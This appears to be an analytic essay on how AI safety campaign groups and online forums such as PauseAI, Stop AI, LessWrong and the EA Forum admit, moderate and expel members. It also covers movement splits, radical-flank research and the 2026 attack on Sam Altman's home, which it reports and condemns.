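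A group that campaigns openly and lawfully can mostly ignore informants, who will learn little that it hasn't told the public. It does have to deal with provocateurs, but it can do so without identifying them. If someone at a meeting proposes smashing a data centre's windows, the organisers can ask him to leave, whether he works for the police or a company or sincerely supports the idea.

### What AI safety groups ask of newcomers

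PauseAI asks very little of people who want to take part and somewhat more of those who want responsibility. Anyone can sign up and join a welcome call, which volunteers host every fortnight, according to PauseAI's joining page. The calls do little to screen people, but they give those who found PauseAI online a first acquaintance in the group, and McAdam's study suggests that such ties matter.

PauseAI volunteers who join a team must sign a volunteer agreement. Confirming it gives them a volunteer role on Discord and access to the teams' channels, according to a copy of the PauseAI page *Join the Operations Team*. Most of the advertised roles ask for two to five hours a week for three months. This time commitment is a modest version of Iannaccone's entry cost, and a sensible one because the group gets useful work from it. Volunteers who handle supporters' personal data must also sign a confidentiality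 agreement, according to PauseAI's privacy policy. Extinction Rebellion has a similar rule in Britain.

These steps select for people who have time and keep their promises. They would not have stopped Rick Gibson, who had plenty of time and would have signed anything he was asked to. They may also put off a parent with two jobs who could have been a persuasive speaker.

PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* covers everyone at its events and in its online spaces. It bans harassment, threats and ridicule, and does not require anyone to sign it. PauseAI's separate *Protesters Code of Conduct* is a personal pledge to stay nonviolent, obey the law and avoid damaging the movement's message or reputation. Neither code requires particular beliefs, so someone who cares only about data centres can accept both, which is partly why PauseAI's chapters contain people with such different worries. The rule about reputation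 is vague enough to cover a protester who criticises PauseAI's leaders to a journalist, though PauseAI may never use it that way.

The French chapter, Pause IA, is a non-profit association based in Paris, according to makesense's *Pause IA*, a page on a French jobs site. French associations often charge an annual subscription and let paid-up members vote at a general meeting, although the 1901 law that governs them requires neither. A subscription gives a group a reliable list of members and shows that they are willing to pay. It is weak evidence that they will volunteer, for example by handing out leaflets, and even a small fee may exclude students who would. If the fee also buys a vote, a wealthy opponent can pay it for a few hundred friends, so how long new members must wait before voting matters more than the size of the fee.

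Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, has proposed a group called Firebell that would require little of new members beyond endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency (Grace 2026, *Memo*). Members would "make noise", which could mean raising the subject at a family dinner, writing to a politician or ringing a bell outside an AI company. They would have a private forum, and perhaps a leaderboard of who had recruited the most people. Grace had not yet settled the wording of the statement when she published the plan in November 2026.

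Grace expects a single statement to keep the message from drifting and to make it easier to police, since members can check a poster or speech against one sentence much more easily than against a long programme. Her plan also relies on dinners and letters to friends, which fits what Snow and his colleagues found about recruitment. She is less worried than many of her colleagues about bringing in outsiders, and wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that involving the public was "not very dangerous".

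But Firebell would select for stated belief, which did not distinguish the people who went to Mississippi from those who stayed at home. Endorsing a sentence takes a few seconds and proves little. A journalist or an AI company's lobbyist could do it and read the private forum, so members would be wise to treat that forum as public. A leaderboard could make this worse by rewarding people for signing up names rather than active members. Bell-shaped earrings, which Grace lists as a symbol, may be her most promising filter. Wearing them to work invites awkward questions, so people who do it have shown some commitment, much as Iannaccone's churchgoers do by wearing unusual clothes.

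### Expulsion without a membership list

Many AI safety volunteers have no formal membership to lose, unlike trade union members, who lose their vote and benefits if the union expels them. PauseAI can only exclude these volunteers from what it controls, such as its Discord server, events and teams.

PauseAI's penalties range from a quiet conversation through formal warnings and suspension to a permanent ban from all its spaces. One official, the Designated Safeguarding Contact, receives complaints and can suspend someone while looking into them, though a suspension at this stage is not a finding of guilt. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* limits the details of a complaint to the few people who need them. This protects people who complain, but makes it hard for other members to tell whether a ban was fair.

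The accused person has less protection. Neither the code nor the protocol provides for an appeal. PauseAI promises an independent contact for complaints about the safeguarding official or senior leaders, but that person's name was still "to be confirmed". The code also makes it a violation to argue with someone who has raised a concern, so a volunteer who disputes a complaint with the person who made it could commit a second offence. PauseAI forbids knowingly false reports, which would cover an accusation like the one that ruined Albertson if someone could prove it was false.

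Even a fair ban can't stop a volunteer from appearing to represent the group. He can still stand on a public pavement at the next march with a home-made PauseAI sign, and a reporter may well describe him as a member. This matters most when someone turns to violence. Transformer found that alleged threats against OpenAI employees in November 2025 drew attention to every group protesting against AI, including those with no connection to the case. The group can then publish a statement that the banned volunteer doesn't speak for it, which is more convincing if it can cite the rule he broke and a dated record of his removal.

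## How do online forums decide who may take part?

Because moderators control every page of an online forum, they can shut someone out more completely than a campaign's organisers can. This gives them a good deal of influence over the AI safety movement, since many campaigners first came across the issue online.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for discussing how to reason well, though many of its posts are now about AI. The EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruists. PauseAI's volunteers talk on the group's Discord server. r/ControlProblem is a subreddit (a self-run community on Reddit) about keeping advanced AI under human control.

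| | LessWrong | EA Forum | PauseAI Discord | r/ControlProblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may post | Anyone whose first submission passes review | Anyone, after a check on the first submission | Anyone who joins, but team channels require a volunteer agreement | Reddit users, who should first read an introduction |
| Weight of a vote | Grows with the voter's karma | Same system | No karma | Equal |
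| Who can ban | Head administrator; authors, from their own posts | Moderators, after consulting each other | PauseAI, which can suspend people through its safeguarding official | Volunteer moderators |
| Appeal | None above the head administrator | Online form | None in PauseAI's code | To the same moderators |

### Getting a first post accepted

LessWrong's moderators read each newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, which was still on the site in May 2026, newcomers should write clearly, respond to arguments members have already made and expect a higher standard when they write about AI. The recommended reading starts with the Sequences, about 700 blog posts by Yudkowsky, though beginners can try a selection of 50. Nobody has to read them, but members expect one another to know ideas such as "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers".

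This is a demanding entry requirement of the kind Iannaccone described, and it favours people who enjoy long essays. The moderators publish rejected submissions without the username so that others can check their decisions. One newcomer recalled being told that a post about AI alignment was too simple, and then that a longer version was too complex. The newcomer tried the site's open discussion thread instead, and the moderators banned them. This is only the newcomer's account, but it shows how hard it can be for an outsider to guess what the moderators want.

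The EA Forum is easier to join. Its moderators put most first posts that aren't spam on the front page and move a minority to the author's "personal blog", where fewer people see them.

Around the end of 2024, when it had about 22,000 subscribers, r/ControlProblem had a rule telling people new to the subject to read an introduction before posting. The forum specifically said that posts claiming to solve the control problem, or dismissing it, were unwelcome. A moderator could use that rule to remove a well-informed sceptic as easily as a careless one.

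### How votes affect who gets heard

Members of LessWrong vote posts and comments up or down, and the running total of votes a member receives is called karma. Members with more karma can cast heavier votes, so past popularity gives them more say over what other people read. Members can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which lets them reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

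Karma also determines how often people can post. In January 2025, according to *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, members with fewer than 5 points could write three comments a day and two posts a week. At −1 or below, they could write one comment a day and one post a fortnight. An established member's strong downvote, if worth six points, could therefore take a newcomer from 4 points to −2 and cut her limit from three comments a day to one.

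Raymond Arnold, the moderator who designed the limits, accepted that they would sometimes be unfair to people writing in good faith. He and his colleagues were spending about 20 minutes a day reviewing new or unpopular contributors, and found it tiring to decide when to step in. Stricter limits require votes from several people, but one critic replied that a hostile member could bring friends to vote too. The team later confined the stricter limits to members with negative karma, because it had no reliable way to avoid limiting the wrong people.

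### Who can ban, and who can overrule them

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator, banned the prolific commenter Said Achmiz for three years. He gave his reasons in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. Achmiz often asked authors short, critical questions and implied that anyone who didn't answer was ignorant. Habryka guessed that a satisfactory answer took about five times as long to write as a critical comment, and thought that many authors gave up. Warnings and a three-month posting limit had changed Achmiz's behaviour only briefly, and arguments about his conduct had filled several threads of more than 30,000 words each.

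Habryka supported a severe penalty with an argument from the economics of crime. If someone gains B from an offence and the authorities catch him with probability q, a penalty P deters him only if q × P > B. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Habryka thought veiled aggression was harder to catch than open insults and therefore needed harsher punishment. But this calculation leaves out moderators' mistakes. Behaviour that is hard to prove is also easy to misread, and a heavier penalty does more harm when it is mistaken.

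Habryka, the head moderator, considered appointing independent judges, but thought panels tend to do careless work because their members have little stake in the result. He therefore decides alone, and wrote that "there is no higher appeals process". Critics can argue with him in public or leave. They can also try to persuade Yudkowsky to choose another head moderator, or persuade the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, to replace him. Habryka thinks banned members should nearly always be able to publish a defence on the site.

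In May 2026, a long reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, argued that the ban contradicted LessWrong's stated values. Its author relied on Achmiz to expose weak reasoning and wrote, "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it."

The EA Forum spreads the power to ban more widely. Under *Some moderation team principles*, a moderator can issue a warning alone but must consult the rest of the team before banning anyone. A banned user can appeal through a form described in Lizka Vaintrob's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, though the promised review by someone outside the team had not been fully set up. In one appeal, a panel of three agreed that the forum needed a rule against advocating serious harm, but the moderators involved disagreed about whether the user's post had broken it.

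The Centre for Effective Altruism pays for the EA Forum's moderation and employed the head moderator, Sarah Cheng, when she wrote the *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*. She planned to leave cases involving the centre to moderators who didn't work there, but acknowledged that this couldn't remove her influence entirely.

Reddit limits how the moderators of r/ControlProblem can restrict access to the forum. Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* reported that moderators must now ask Reddit before making a community private, except for restrictions of up to seven days. Reddit automatically approves requests from communities with fewer than 5,000 members, but r/ControlProblem is too large to qualify.

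### Posts written by AI

LessWrong's moderators were already rejecting many AI-written posts before they tightened their rules in 2026. A mid-2025 copy of the site's *Moderation Log* shows ten rejected posts, including eight that moderators turned away because they believed AI had done much of the writing or couldn't rule it out. One of those eight authors had said they used ChatGPT to edit and summarise, but insisted that the arguments were their own.

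Since March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* has required authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block. Computer code, light editing and research help are exempt. Software rejects posts that seem to contain too much unlabelled AI text, even from established members. The moderators want a post to work as testimony, so that an author who sounds confident can explain why. Lawmakers have a similar reason to wonder what an AI-written letter reveals about its sender.

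Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected to the rule because he dictated drafts and had a model tidy them. He thought he would have to label several of his most widely read posts. The moderators replied that four posts he had listed scored zero on their detector, and that light tidying of dictation was fine. But the policy's footnote on what counts as "substantially" edited reads "We'll know it when we see it," so the boundary is vague.

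The EA Forum tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial help, while others posted machine-written text and claimed to have edited it heavily. On 3 July the moderators switched to automatic labels, as Toby Tremlett and Francis Burke (2026) explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*. Posts now get either no label or one of three, ranging from "Partly AI-written" to almost entirely AI-written, and authors can dispute the result. A detector's mistake harms an author less on the EA Forum, where readers can still see the post, than on LessWrong, where it may never appear.

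Reddit lets each subreddit set its own rules. *AI Rules?* (2024), by Travis Lloyd and colleagues, examined more than 300,000 subreddits and found that rules about AI were still uncommon but had more than doubled in number in a year. Fifteen moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) mostly had to rely on clues such as writing style to spot AI-generated posts. Reddit now offers moderators an optional AI tool that can flag or remove posts that break a community's rules, which it had tested in over 700 communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

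### Does strict vetting drive good newcomers away?

Wikipedia is the best-studied example of quality control that went too far. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and colleagues studied why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. To check whether newcomers had become worse, they rated the first edits of about 2,100 people who had joined over a decade. The share who edited in good faith stayed fairly stable in the later years. But experienced editors, helped by software that finds and reverses suspect changes within seconds, were undoing more of these good-faith newcomers' work, and newcomers whose edits were undone were less likely to stay. Changes that newer editors made to the written rules also rarely lasted.

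The newcomers whose work was undone may have been less capable or less committed to begin with, so the comparison could overstate the harm. However, Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated several of the tests on hundreds of other wikis in 2018 and got similar results, so the pattern is not unique to Wikipedia.

LessWrong's moderators send feedback to people they reject, which is kinder than having a program silently undo their work, as Wikipedia did. LessWrong's automatic AI detector is closer to Wikipedia's approach. But losing newcomers harms a forum less than an encyclopedia, because a forum doesn't need thousands of people to keep millions of articles up to date. The greater danger for LessWrong is a narrow membership. A nurse with a good argument about hospitals and AI might fail the review because she doesn't know the site's vocabulary.

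Moderators also have reason to fear sudden growth. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), Charles Kiene, Andrés Monroy-Hernández and Hill studied r/NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories that grew from hundreds of thousands of subscribers to millions after Reddit began showing it to new users by default. The dozen participants they interviewed thought the subreddit had handled the growth well. The researchers credited an active team of moderators, members who taught newcomers the rules, and software that caught violations, but this is only one successful case.

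LessWrong had its own surge of newcomers in April 2023, after *Time* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for AI development to stop. In the thread *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator suggested limiting members by default to one comment a day and one post a week until others had upvoted them. LessWrong later adopted looser limits. PauseAI's Discord has no karma system to slow newcomers down, so if many of the people who signed up in September 2026 joined the server, its volunteers would have had to teach them the rules.

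### Do early members keep control?

Shaw and Hill tested Michels's iron law in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using the complete editing records of 683 wikis. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones undid more work by experienced contributors who were not administrators. These were volunteer wikis, many of them about games and television, so the result may not apply directly to a discussion forum with paid staff.

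LessWrong's voting system could produce similar entrenchment, because members who have been popular for years cast the heaviest votes. Habryka suspected that moderators and a small group of very active members cast nearly all the votes once an argument was a few replies deep. He hadn't checked, because the site keeps votes private even from administrators unless they are investigating abuse.

Nathan Schneider, who studies how online communities govern themselves, thinks software encourages this concentration of power. In *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* (2021), he calls the usual arrangement "implicit feudalism". Whoever starts a group on Facebook, Reddit or Discord can appoint moderators and remove members, but members have no built-in way to vote the founder out. An ordinary garden club with bylaws and elections can be more democratic. Founders could still hold elections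 and promise to respect the results, so the software makes democracy harder but not impossible.

Habryka answers that members can leave, and that leaving "probably isn't that big of a deal". This is reasonable for a casual reader but less convincing for someone who wants to work in AI safety, whose future employers and collaborators may read the site.

### Is AI safety a closed community?

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about how the world works and what policy should follow. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the term to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. A newcomer might learn the field's assumptions on a forum, get advice on finding a job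 in the field, and then produce research that others discuss on the same forum.

Drawing on that work, Silva and Oduro (2026) describe the community in *Whose Safety?* as dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and a base largely outside universities. They also used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

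The definitions explain part of that gap. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly count as safety. Their method also doesn't directly measure who posts on forums. Roytburg and Miller provide better evidence of separation. They studied which researchers write papers together and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

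In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on practical problems in existing systems, much of it unconnected to extinction. Their review doesn't refute Ahmed and colleagues, who studied a particular network, including its blogs and forums, but it does show that the field extends beyond that network.

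LessWrong's members also reward some criticism of their own views. Arnold pointed out that one of the site's most upvoted posts had long been an attack on the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. The post's author, Holden Karnofsky, was already well known to readers and argued in a style they liked. Their response to a critic who rejects that style would be a harder test of their openness.

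### Why a campaign can't run like a forum

Members of a forum can disagree indefinitely because they don't have to act together. They need shared rules about conduct, but not a shared position on whether to pause AI. But a campaign has to agree on a demand, a date for a march and someone to speak to the press. Its organisers may reasonably ask a person who opposes a pause to leave a planning meeting, even if LessWrong users would upvote her arguments heavily.

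Some of a campaigner's ordinary work would also break a forum's rules. The EA Forum asks its members to "inform, rather than persuade", moves posts that back a political candidate off the front page, and discourages people from asking friends to vote for their posts. Campaigners routinely ask friends to sign petitions. Careful forum members give the other side's best argument and state every doubt, but these habits can weaken a speech at a rally.

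LessWrong members could argue about PauseAI US without reaching agreement, but PauseAI's leaders had to decide whether to keep endorsing the US group's leadership.

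## Why do movements split, and does a radical wing help or harm the rest?

PauseAI had already lost two of its more militant supporters in 2024, when Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after an argument about breaking the law. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman.

### Why do groups break up?

Researchers used to explain splits mostly by what happened inside a group, such as a clash of beliefs or a contest between leaders. In 1997 the sociologist Deborah Balser compared four American organisations and argued that outside pressures matter too: political opportunities, repression, the supply of money and other resources, and dealings with other groups. Members who disagree can work together for years until one of these changes and forces them to choose.

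In August 1964 the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which supplied many of Freedom Summer's organisers, helped a mostly Black delegation from Mississippi challenge the state's all-white one at the Democratic convention. The party offered the challengers two seats. Many in SNCC decided that white liberals would never be dependable allies, and over the next two years the organisation moved towards Black Power, while older civil rights groups kept working with the Democrats.

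Impatience may explain PauseAI's split better than repression or money, since the group had faced no crackdown and had little money to fight over. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years has less time to wait for letters to politicians to work. Reichstadter also had experience with other methods. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that in 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

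Kirchner also gave up little by leaving. A trade unionist who leads a breakaway loses access to a strike fund and a building, but Kirchner already had social media accounts and had run protests under the name "No AGI". In a statement quoted in the EA Forum thread *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US acknowledged that it had worked with him on a lawful protest outside OpenAI in February 2024. Gamson found that factions hurt a group's chances of success, but a quick break may do less damage than years of argument, because each side can then use the tactics it believes in.

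### Stop AI's blockade and trial

Stop AI's best-known protest was on 22 February 2025. Its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's office and sat down in front of it, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. The police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

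Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Her side had wanted Sam Altman of OpenAI to testify, and someone from the public defender's office had served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A court threw out the subpoena in December 2025.

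The jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespass, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, or about a week after time served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Her jailing seems to have brought Stop AI more publicity than the trial did. About 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall on the first morning of the trial, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that answered the group's press release.

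Other protesters have since used similar tactics. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were arrested (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

Stop AI has also confronted and criticised people who share its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. That April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who has warned about extinction. Transformer reports that Stop AI has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that one of the group's most prominent supporters, Émile Torres, is a well-known critic of the whole AI safety field.

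### How small groups turn violent

Some small groups that quarrel with their allies eventually become violent, though blockades and insults are a long way from violence. The sociologist Donatella della Porta has spent decades studying how this happens. In *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013), she compared left-wing groups in Italy and Germany, right-wing groups in Italy, Basque nationalists in Spain and Islamist groups, relying heavily on militants' accounts of their own lives.

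In her account, the process often starts when the police respond harshly to protest. Some activists conclude that the state can't be reformed, and they may also want to avenge friends who were injured or killed. Meanwhile protest is dying down, so groups compete for fewer supporters, and some try to stand out by being more militant. Friends who have been through street fights then go underground together.

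Life underground makes it harder to turn back. Members have to hide, so they lose touch with anyone who might contradict them. They need money, weapons and safe flats, and getting these leads to more crimes. They judge their actions by the standards of the few people they still talk to, and anyone who leaves loses every friend.

Della Porta picked groups that had turned violent, so her work can't show how many small, isolated groups face the same pressures and stay peaceful. Stop AI met some of her conditions in 2025. It was small and on bad terms with its natural allies, and several of its members had been arrested. But it worked in public, and the police, who offered protesters a different place to stand on the pavement, were much milder than the Italian police of the 1970s.

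### Stop AI breaks with its co-founder

According to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member in November 2025 who had refused to give him access to the group's money. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and reports that Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence. In a statement quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, Stop AI said Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Transformer goes further, reporting that the victim had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons.

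Stop AI said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after people called the police to say that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". No attack followed, and Kirchner disappeared. His former colleagues still hadn't seen him when Kaufmyn's trial began, and she used the press conference to urge him to get in touch. No court has tested any of these allegations.

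Stop AI reported its most militant leader, although della Porta's theory suggests that a small group under pressure would follow him. The group later said it had removed both founders in 2025, but its loose boundaries made it difficult to remove people. Gazetteer SF found Reichstadter, one of the founders, speaking at the press conference in 2026 and described him as an affiliated activist.

PauseAI US responded to the lockdown by saying it had not worked with Stop AI since the group was founded. It also disclosed the joint protest with Kirchner in 2024. Disclosing the protest was sensible as well as honest, because reporters would have found out anyway.

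### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3.40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair.

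The federal criminal complaint published by the US Department of Justice (2026) charges a Texas man with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes petrol bombs under American law. Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill the head of an AI company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). State prosecutors added charges of attempted murder, attempted arson and possessing a destructive device, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

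Officers say they found a document called "Your Last Warning", which allegedly called for killing AI company chiefs and their investors and listed names and addresses (Local News Matters, 2026). On 5 May Moreno-Gama, who, unlike Kaufmyn, has not been convicted, pleaded not guilty to the state charges. His public defender said Moreno-Gama had been in a mental health crisis, had not wanted to hurt anyone and was facing excessive charges (Associated Press, 2026).

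His known links to campaign groups are limited. According to PauseAI (2026), he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and had no role in the organisation. He posted 34 messages in that time. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied by threatening to ban him if he called for violence, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). After the attack, PauseAI removed him from the server and Discord banned him from its platform, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported.

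He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says somebody told him firmly that it would, and he never posted again. Both accounts come from groups with an interest in distancing themselves from him, but Goldman's article doesn't contradict them. If the accounts are right, della Porta's theory of friends who go underground together doesn't fit this case.

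Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people when a gun was fired near Altman's property. It was unclear whether they had been aiming at him, so the incident is weak evidence about the movement.

Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring the violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the movement, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made much the same argument about Kirchner. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objected to treating all these groups alike and to blaming violence on the existence of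 groups that want a pause. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment.

Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible. Fortune reported that Moreno-Gama had a manifesto warning of extinction, so the idea probably had something to do with his alleged actions. But two men, one missing and the other described by his lawyer as mentally ill, are too few to show how often the message has this effect. Many people have heard it and responded peacefully, for example by signing a petition.

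### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Sociologists call the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics its radical flank. It may make moderate groups look reasonable or make the whole movement look dangerous.

Herbert Haines found evidence for the first effect in 1984. He traced outside donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. After SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality turned to Black Power, donations to them fell. Moderate organisations such as the National Urban League received far more than before, especially around the years of the big urban riots. Haines thought that companies and foundations had started funding moderates because they feared the radicals. His evidence is only a correlation, though, and white donors' sympathy for civil rights might have grown without the radicals.

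Voters seem to have reacted differently from donors. In a 2020 study, Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests swung towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. He used rainfall as a source of chance variation to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and concluded that they moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans. The same riots may therefore have both increased donations to the Urban League and helped to elect Richard Nixon.

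More recently, researchers have used experiments. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six in which people read about protesters who used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. Readers thought the extreme tactics immoral and felt they had less in common with the people who used them.

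Two years later, Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson studied how a radical group affects the other groups in its movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, the moderate group looked less radical by comparison, so participants supported it more, even though its description hadn't changed. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

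Markus Ostarek and colleagues, some of them from Social Change Lab, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, a net change of around 40 people in the sample. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protest, so other news that month could have contributed to the rise.

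These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different groups.

| Study | Who used radical tactics | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haines | Other groups and rioters | Donations to moderate groups | Rose |
| Wasow | Rioters | White voters' choices | 1.5 to 7.9 points towards Republicans |
| Feinberg and colleagues | The movement being judged | Support for that movement | Fell in six experiments out of six |
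| Simpson and colleagues | A separate group | Support for a moderate group | Rose |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Just Stop Oil | Support for Friends of the Earth | Rose about 3 points |

People seem to punish the group they hold responsible and to view a more moderate group more favourably by comparison. So a moderate group gains only if the public can tell it apart from the radicals. This was easy in the experiments, because participants had just read a description of each group. Friends of the Earth was also easy to tell apart from Just Stop Oil, because it was more than fifty years older and has a very different name.

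Suppose a radical protest raises support for a moderate group by g points among the share s of the public who can tell it apart from the radical group, and lowers support by l points among everyone else. The overall change is s × g − (1 − s) × l, so the moderates gain only if s is greater than l ÷ (g + l). If g is 3 points, taken from the Just Stop Oil study, and l is an invented 6 points, more than two-thirds of the public would have to be able to tell the groups apart. It seems very unlikely that two-thirds of Americans could tell PauseAI from Stop AI.

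Attempted murder would presumably make l much larger than a blockade does, and it could also frighten off volunteers. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared nonviolent campaigns against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006, and found that an armed group fighting for the same cause had no consistent effect on success overall but tended to reduce participation in the nonviolent campaign. Most of those campaigns aimed to topple regimes, which is far from what PauseAI does. Still, Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members had become anxious about being associated with the attack.

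Researchers don't yet seem to have published an experiment on AI protest tactics. Social Change Lab has studied which worries about AI alarm the public. A useful experiment would show people a report of a PauseAI march, either alone or next to a report of a Stop AI blockade, and ask whether they support PauseAI and whether they support a pause. Giving PauseAI a dissimilar name in half of the reports would show how much the similarity between the two groups' names matters.

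### What can PauseAI gain by disowning violence?

PauseAI forbids violence and lawbreaking, and it condemned the attack on Altman's home without qualification. Its allies did too, including the Future of Life Institute, whose chief executive called the attack "despicable" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Statements like these matter most to people who read past the headline. PauseAI published the number of messages and the warning, and said that the suspect had no role. News reports repeated these details, so a politician's assistant who looked into the story before a meeting would have found a clear answer. But many readers will have seen only a headline like Goldman's, which named PauseAI and Stop AI together.

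A record from before the attack is more persuasive than a statement afterwards. PauseAI's leaders had refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter break the law two years before the attack, and a moderator had warned Moreno-Gama four months before it. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 to run its public engagement. According to Transformer, the centre quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risk. That was better than keeping him, but the centre should have checked his old interviews before hiring him.

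PauseAI's policy is much weaker as a way of preventing violence. Banning talk of violence on a forum removes the talk, but the person may only go quiet, as Moreno-Gama did on Stop AI's forum. Moderators could do more by speaking privately to someone whose messages worry them and by telling the police about a credible threat. They would have to do this sparingly, because "close to midnight" is an ordinary thing to write on a server full of people who fear extinction, and a group that treats every gloomy member as a suspect will lose people, just as a group that hunts for infiltrators will.

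Excluding everyone who wants to break the law may also have a drawback, because the people who leave end up in a group with fewer moderates to argue with them. Sizemore thinks Stop AI's protests reduce the danger by giving people "something other than violence to do", but there is no good evidence on whether she is right. PauseAI can keep its own marches lawful without settling that question, and it can decline to organise blockades without equating them with firebombings. If Simpson and his colleagues are right, it might benefit from a peaceful blockade, provided the public knew that another group had organised it.

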